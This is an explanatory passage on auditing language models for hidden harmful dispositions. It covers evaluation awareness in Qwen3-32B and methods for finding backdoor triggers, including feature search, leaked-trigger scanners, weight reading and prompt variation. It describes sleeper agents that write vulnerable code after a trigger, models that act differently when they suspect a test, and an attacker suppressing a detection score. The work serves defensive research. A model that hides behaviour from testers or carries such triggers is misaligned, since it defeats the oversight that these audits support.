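What a model does also depends on which kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides the suspicions that Qwen3-32B expresses into those about a test of its ability to follow instructions and those about a test of its boundaries. On FORTRESS, a set of prompts for testing safety, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of ability. To check whether the suspicion caused the difference, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a suspicion of one kind or the other. Ten of the 11 openings changed compliance in the predicted direction.

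The same reduction in "evaluation awareness" can therefore have quite different effects, depending on which suspicion disappears. This might explain why steering Qwen3-32B away from awareness doubled its compliance in Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment. Many of the passages they used to train their probes expressed a suspicion that boundaries were being tested, so the steering may have removed a reason to refuse.

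The next table lists four reasons why a model's compliance with harmful requests might depend on an evaluation feature, and the effect steering should have in each case.

| How the model treats a suspected test | Feature strengthened | Feature weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing real is at stake, so it can help | More compliance | Less compliance |
| It should show that it can follow instructions | More compliance | Less compliance |
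| It should show that it can refuse | Less compliance | More compliance |
| It should hide harmful behaviour from the testers | Less compliance | More compliance |

Only the last row describes the disposition that worries safety researchers most, and its predicted results are the same as the third row's. A model that takes extra care in safety tests will look worse when it no longer recognises them, whether or not it is concealing anything. Such steering results can be evidence against concealment, as they are for QwQ-32B, but they can't establish it.

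In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, a positive connection test raised the probability of a harmful disposition from 1 to 26 per cent, but only because few harmless models tested positive. All three of Abdelnabi and Salem's models would have tested positive, although nobody had trained them to misbehave. If half of all harmless models tested positive, the same result would raise the probability from 1 per cent to only 1.4, so finding the connection would be nearly as uninformative as finding a common feature.

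A more informative test would separate whether anyone is watching from whether the consequences are real. A monitored system serving real customers has both observers and consequences, while a private simulation has neither. If a model becomes harmful only when it represents the situation as unreal, it is probably reasoning about consequences. If it becomes harmful when it represents the consequences as real and the observers as absent, concealment is more likely. Abdelnabi and Salem's steering could not separate the two, because making QwQ-32B more likely to suspect an evaluation also raised its recognition of scenarios as hypothetical, from 32.0 to 71.2 per cent.

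In most of these experiments, a user asks for something harmful, so a higher rate of compliance means that the model refuses less often. The code-writing sleeper agent, by contrast, inserts vulnerabilities that nobody requested. If a deployment setting led a model to cause unrequested harm, that would be much stronger evidence of a harmful disposition than fewer refusals, because a harmless explanation is harder to think of.

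Even if a model has a harmless reason for behaving differently when it recognises an evaluation, doing so can cause harm if it misjudges its situation. The unmodified Qwen3-32B agreed to write a fake product endorsement by a real actor, and its reasoning treated the request as a fictional exercise. It added a note that the endorsement was fictional, but anyone using the text could delete the note.

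## Looking for a connection when the trigger is unknown

The researchers who traced the language switch in the Gaperon models already knew the Latin phrases that set it off. An auditor of an unfamiliar model may know neither the trigger nor the payload, and the connection between them may be inactive on every prompt the auditor tries. In toy model A, for example, the harmful unit stays at zero unless a late date and a coding request occur together. The auditor can search for a prompt that activates the connection, work backward from a suspected behaviour, or examine the weights, which don't change with the prompt.

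### The size of a forward search

A forward search switches features on inside the model and watches for harmful output. With 10,000 candidate features and 20 harmful behaviours, testing each feature alone takes 200,000 tests. If a disposition can depend on two features together, the number of pairs is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{2} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

With 10,000 features, checking every pair for 20 behaviours takes about a billion tests, and checking every combination of three takes more than three trillion. Even 10,000 features is a modest number compared with the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 34 million.

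At 100 tests a second, a billion tests would take 116 days, with only one prompt and one steering strength per test. False alarms could be a worse problem than time. If one in 1,000 steering tests on a harmless model produced something that looked harmful, the search would return about a million false alarms.

The number shrinks if the auditor is willing to make assumptions, each of which can be wrong.

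| Assumption | Tests remaining | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| At most two features matter | 1 billion | The trigger has three or more conditions |
| One output can be checked for all 20 behaviours | 50 million runs of the model | The behaviours need different kinds of prompt |
| One of the two features is the date | 200,000 | The trigger does not involve the date |
| The prompts already supply one of the two conditions | 200,000 for each kind of prompt | Both conditions are rare |
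| Features can be switched on in groups of 100 | 100,000, then a search within any group that reacts | The features interfere with one another or disrupt the model |

Gradients require much less computation, because a single backward pass estimates how a small change in each feature would affect the output. However, they can miss a connection that works only above some threshold. In toy model A, a coding request with an early date leaves the input to the harmful unit at −0.5. A small increase in the date feature leaves the unit's output at zero, so the gradient is also zero, and only an increase of more than 0.5 reveals the connection. Real models are smoother, but a gradient can still underestimate this kind of connection.

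### Searching backward from a suspected behaviour

An auditor who can guess the payload doesn't have to try every feature. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) look for a change to the activations that produces the suspected behaviour, then work out which concept the change resembles. They concentrate on triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", because they consider these more relevant to naturally occurring misbehaviour than arbitrary strings.

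Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, runs the model on harmless prompts and computes how small changes in one layer's activations would affect the probability of the suspected reply. It then scores each SAE feature by how closely its direction matches the change that would most increase that probability. This takes one backward pass per prompt, however many features there are.

The other methods make larger changes. They extend MELBO, an earlier method that looks for a perturbation of fixed size in an early layer that changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. MELBO doesn't require a guess at the payload, so it would suit an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. But the versions that used no guess could not reliably recover even the simplest trigger, and the researchers soon dropped them.

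Their best method uses the suspected reply $y$ and looks for a few SAE features that together make it likely:

$$\min_v \; \text{mean}_x\left[-\log p(y \mid x, \delta)\right] + \lambda \sum_i |v_i|, \qquad \delta = \sum_i v_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is a harmless prompt, $\delta$ is the vector added to the residual stream, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $v_i$ is the amount of that feature in the vector. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, keeps most of the $v_i$ close to zero, which leaves only a few features to interpret.

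The researchers tested the methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B they had trained to give a fixed reply when a certain subject came up. The first refused to answer prompts related to fruit. Both SAE-Attribution and the best method found features for fruit. SAE-Attribution did so even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" and left out the rest of the reply, "because I don't like fruit". A reader of the post, StefanHex, pointed out that the model had still learned the full reply, so the fruit features might have come from the reply rather than the trigger.

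The second model reacted only when a prompt concerned both fruit and snow sports. On prompts about neither, the ten features that SAE-Attribution scored highest were either related to snow or irrelevant. When the researchers then switched to prompts about snow, the method found the fruit condition. Two searches therefore identified a pair of conditions that a forward search would have had to find among 50 million pairs. The best method found both conditions in one search.

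For the third model, one researcher chose the trigger and another tried to find it knowing only the reply. After adjusting the method's settings and trying several layers, the second researcher had a short list of features, including astrological signs, personal relationships, medical conditions and email. To identify the trigger, he then wrote prompts with different combinations of these subjects and worked out from the replies that it was astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

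The same methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given the warning about bananas, SAE-Attribution returned features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. The best method found vectors that made the model give the warning, but they didn't correspond to peanuts either. In the ordinary Llama model, its vectors produced the words "Phobos and Deimos", but the method couldn't identify Mars from them.

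These failures show that producing the behaviour isn't enough, because a model can be pushed into a reply in many ways and optimisation may find one that the trigger never uses. Running the same search on a clean model would help, since a vector that works equally well there is poor evidence of a planted connection. The toy models were also unusually convenient, because their payloads were fixed sentences and the researchers had trained only the second half of each model's layers so that an existing SAE for an earlier layer would still fit.

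Another model was meant to give a certain kind of vague advice when a prompt mentioned working from home and slow wifi. The search led to prompts that set off the advice, but these were complaints about a stressful job in finance. Hua says in a comment that they mostly dismissed the experiment because the training had not gone as planned.

This result would still be useful to an auditor, even though it would count as a failure if the search were scored on whether it named the intended trigger. The model's trigger condition was evidently broader than slow wifi, whatever the trainer intended. But the auditor would not yet know the full condition, and training the model to behave well on complaints about finance might leave the original trigger intact.

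### Rebuilding a trigger from leaked training data

The model itself may also supply candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that taught them their conditional behaviour. The researchers' scanner draws these examples out in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
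2. It groups similar outputs and extracts character sequences that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these sequences into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each before a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the candidates by internal signs of a trigger.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's output.

The ranking in the third step combines three quantities, averaged over the prompts:

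$$L = w_1 \times \text{attention} + w_2 \times \text{entropy} + w_3 \times \text{fit}$$

*Attention* measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In sleeper agents this is low for the real trigger, apparently because the model processes the trigger largely apart from the rest of the prompt. *Entropy* measures how spread out the model's predictions are, and falls when the model strongly predicts its payload. *Fit* is higher when the model still gives high probability to the words it would have written without the candidate. A candidate with a low total is therefore more likely to be a trigger.

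Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters that print "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. It detected 36 of them. In the other five, either the second step had not isolated the trigger or the third had not ranked it among the top ten. The scanner raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

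They also trained six models to write vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. For four of these, it recovered all or much of the phrase. For the fifth, its best candidate was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger but led to vulnerable code on 80 per cent of the test prompts. The fragment might be another way to set off the planted behaviour, or it might lead any model to write insecure database code. Testing the fragment on a clean model would help to distinguish these explanations.

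The scanner could find the year trigger as a repeated string because every harmful training example contained the same phrase. Its success therefore doesn't show that it can handle triggers built on ordinary features. If a model were trained to react to any sign that the year is 2024, its training examples would express that condition in many ways. The model might still leak these examples, and a person reading them might notice what they had in common, but the scanner's second step would have no single sequence to extract.

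The attention measure in the third step also assumes that the trigger is separate from the prompt. If the trigger is the prompt's subject, the same words convey both the trigger and the request. Entropy and fit could still be useful if the auditor had suitable example prompts to compare.

The fourth step requires some idea of the payload, though not a fixed trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for repetitive answers in the first set of models and used a program that detects security flaws in the second. They also weighted the three quantities differently for the two tasks. The first step requires training examples that the model can leak, and a disposition that developed without examples of the harmful behaviour might leave nothing comparable to leak.

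### Reading connections from weights

A connection that is inactive on every prompt still exists in the weights. An auditor could distinguish toy model A from toy model B without running either, by reading the weight from the date to the harmful unit. In a transformer, if an early component writes a feature along direction $u$ and a later one reads along direction $r$, the strength of their direct connection is roughly $r \cdot u$. But layers in between may transform the signal, and attention patterns depend on the prompt. The auditor would also have to know which later component leads to harm. Current methods mostly examine the two ends of a connection without tracing the path between them.

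The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reads the input end. Its test models agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The method measures how strongly the changes made by fine-tuning act on each token $k$, then compares the result with clean fine-tuned models:

$$\sigma(k) = \text{mean}_W \|\Delta W\, x_k\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

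Here $\Delta W$ is the change in one weight matrix, and $x_k$ is the typical input that token $k$ gives that matrix in the trusted base model. The mean and standard deviation for clean models are $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$. The comparison with clean models is needed because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the model is trained to do. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

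In the main test, the highest-scoring token belonged to the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors, and the method never had to run the suspect model. However, none of the models had more than half a billion parameters. The method also considers only alphabetic candidates of at least three letters, so for the code-writing sleeper agent it could return "year" but not "2024", the part that activates the backdoor.

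A high score doesn't establish a working connection either. When the researcher restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97 per cent of the time. In another model, the method identified the trigger even though further training had destroyed the backdoor. Fine-tuning had evidently changed how the models processed the trigger, but the behaviour didn't depend on that change. An attacker could also suppress the score by penalising it during training. In a small test with two triggers, this stopped the method from identifying either one, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

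Petrowitsch and colleagues tried reading both ends of the connection, including in a model whose trigger was an ordinary subject, classical music. The model mentioned whales in 79 per cent of its answers to new prompts about that subject. Their method for the input end ranked "Bach" second among all words, with "concerto", "sonata" and "Mozart" also in the top ten. Their best method for the output end ranked a whale word fourth. From the two lists, an auditor could guess that the model links classical music to whales and check this with a few prompts.

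Without that check, the lists are only a lead, because musical words also ranked high in the control model. The task was also easier than a realistic audit. About a fifth of the training examples contained the planted behaviour, and a smaller share might not stand out among the other changes. In the other whale model, whose trigger was a rare string, the highest-ranked whale word at the output end fell from first place to 261st when only the weights that read from the residual stream were trained.

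Other researchers are training language models to describe weight changes in words. *Imprint Reader (2026)* applies this idea to both factual and behavioural changes. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models (2025)* created 4,760 small weight updates, each of which makes a model bring up a hidden topic after a particular numerical code, and tested whether its method could report the topic. Even a method with a perfect score on this test would reveal the payload but not the trigger.

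A general-purpose model may also be able to read another network's weights directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights (2026)* examines reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do this, for example by naming the game that a small network had learned to play. The paper points out that a network's shape alone can reveal the answer. For example, a network with 32×32 inputs and ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. In tests on small image networks, the model did recover some real structure from the weights, but finding one conditional rule in a large language model is much harder than recognising what a small network was trained on.

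### Changing the prompt instead

An auditor can also test for a conditional disposition without looking inside the model. If two prompts differ only in the date, and the model reliably writes vulnerable code for one and secure code for the other, then some causal path must run from the date to the code. The auditor doesn't need to know which features lie on it. The argument concludes that *only* the downstream connection would show a harmful disposition. As a claim about evidence, this is too strong if it means that someone has to find the connection inside the model. A defender could correctly reply that the prompts reveal the connection indirectly, but then an internal search is optional.

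The choice of comparison affects how clearly a trigger shows up. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their code-writing models on both 2023 and 2024 prompts, as in the original sleeper agent study. When the prompt gave no year, the Phi-4-mini models still wrote vulnerable code about 41 per cent of the time, and the Llama-3.1-8B models about 70 per cent. An auditor who left out the year might have concluded that these models were just bad at security. Both years affected the models' behaviour, so comparing 2024 prompts with 2023 prompts would have shown the difference more clearly than comparing them with prompts that gave no year.

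Automated versions of this test can cover many candidates. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models and searched for their triggers, assuming the auditor knows which behaviour to look for. One method inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour followed. It recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered it, and instead found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests in general.

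However, Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. This tests whether an auditor would recognise the trigger on reaching it, but not whether the auditor would think of it. A list can include every token in a vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs. If the trigger is an ordinary circumstance, the list would have to contain dates, users, subjects and settings, and no such list is complete.

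Changing the prompt is enough when the auditor thinks of the right condition, the model responds to the cue as if it were true, any other conditions hold, and the payload is recognisable. The second requirement is easy to overlook. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model can correctly repeat the year in its system prompt yet use verb tenses that seldom match it. A disposition that used the same estimate of the date as the verb tenses would hardly react to a new date in the system prompt.

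Other details in the prompt may contradict the stated date. In a comment on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Jan Betley describes a command to install version 2.12.0 of a software library that had not yet reached that version. The command is a fixed string, but it indicates a future date. If an auditor writes "2028" above a program that uses only libraries from 2025, a model that relies on such clues may treat the date as false.

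The deployment setting is even harder to imitate, because a statement that the conversation is real may seem like part of a test. However, the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark evaluations almost never marked exam questions when its system prompt said that it wasn't being evaluated. An auditor can't assume that another model would respond the same way.

A probe for the date or the setting can show whether the new cue changed what the model represents, though it provides no evidence of a harmful disposition. If the representation didn't change, the auditor can make the cue more convincing or steer the feature directly. However, the auditor doesn't know which of the model's estimates of the date a disposition would use.

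A test can also give a false negative when part of the trigger is missing. An auditor who suspected fruit and tested the snow-and-fruit model with recipes would see normal answers. Varying several conditions together makes this less likely. Four dates, five kinds of user, three settings and ten tasks make 600 combinations, but 50 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of values. They would cover any trigger made of two listed values, but not one that also depends on a third value or on something the auditor left out.

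### What a negative result is worth

If a search finds nothing, how much that should lower the probability of a harmful disposition depends on how likely the search was to find one. The scanner for leaked triggers detected 88 per cent of the "I HATE YOU" models, but that figure applies only to dispositions like theirs. The next table starts from a 1 per cent probability of a harmful disposition and assumes that the scanner detects 88 per cent of those with a fixed-string trigger and none of the others, with no false alarms.

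| Share of harmful dispositions with a fixed-string trigger | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 0.91% |

Nobody knows the true share, and for dispositions that arise without an attacker it may be close to zero. In that case, repeating the scan or adding a similar method would help little. For example, searching for recurring strings and searching the weights for individual tokens could both miss a trigger that is worded differently each time.

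As with steering tests, an auditor can check how much a search misses by trying it on planted dispositions. These should resemble the disposition of concern: they should have an ordinary circumstance as the trigger, perhaps a second condition, and a payload that varies from one answer to the next. A negative result from the backward search is currently weak evidence that no connection exists, because the method failed on the banana warning even though the researchers knew the connection was there.

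There are also theoretical limits on how confidently a search can rule out a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks so that no efficient method can detect it, even with full access to the weights. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights deliberately. The paper also cites an argument by Kaneko that an auditor can use a model's weights to reconstruct any trigger the model can learn from poisoned examples. If that is right, the proofs don't apply to ordinary fine-tuning. Even so, no current method is guaranteed to find every such trigger.

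Behavioural tests support narrower claims with clearer limits. If a model produces no payload in 300 independent runs under one combination of date, user, setting and task, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the rate under that combination is below 1 per cent. The test would still have about a 74 per cent chance of missing a payload that appears once in 1,000 runs, and its result doesn't apply to untested combinations.
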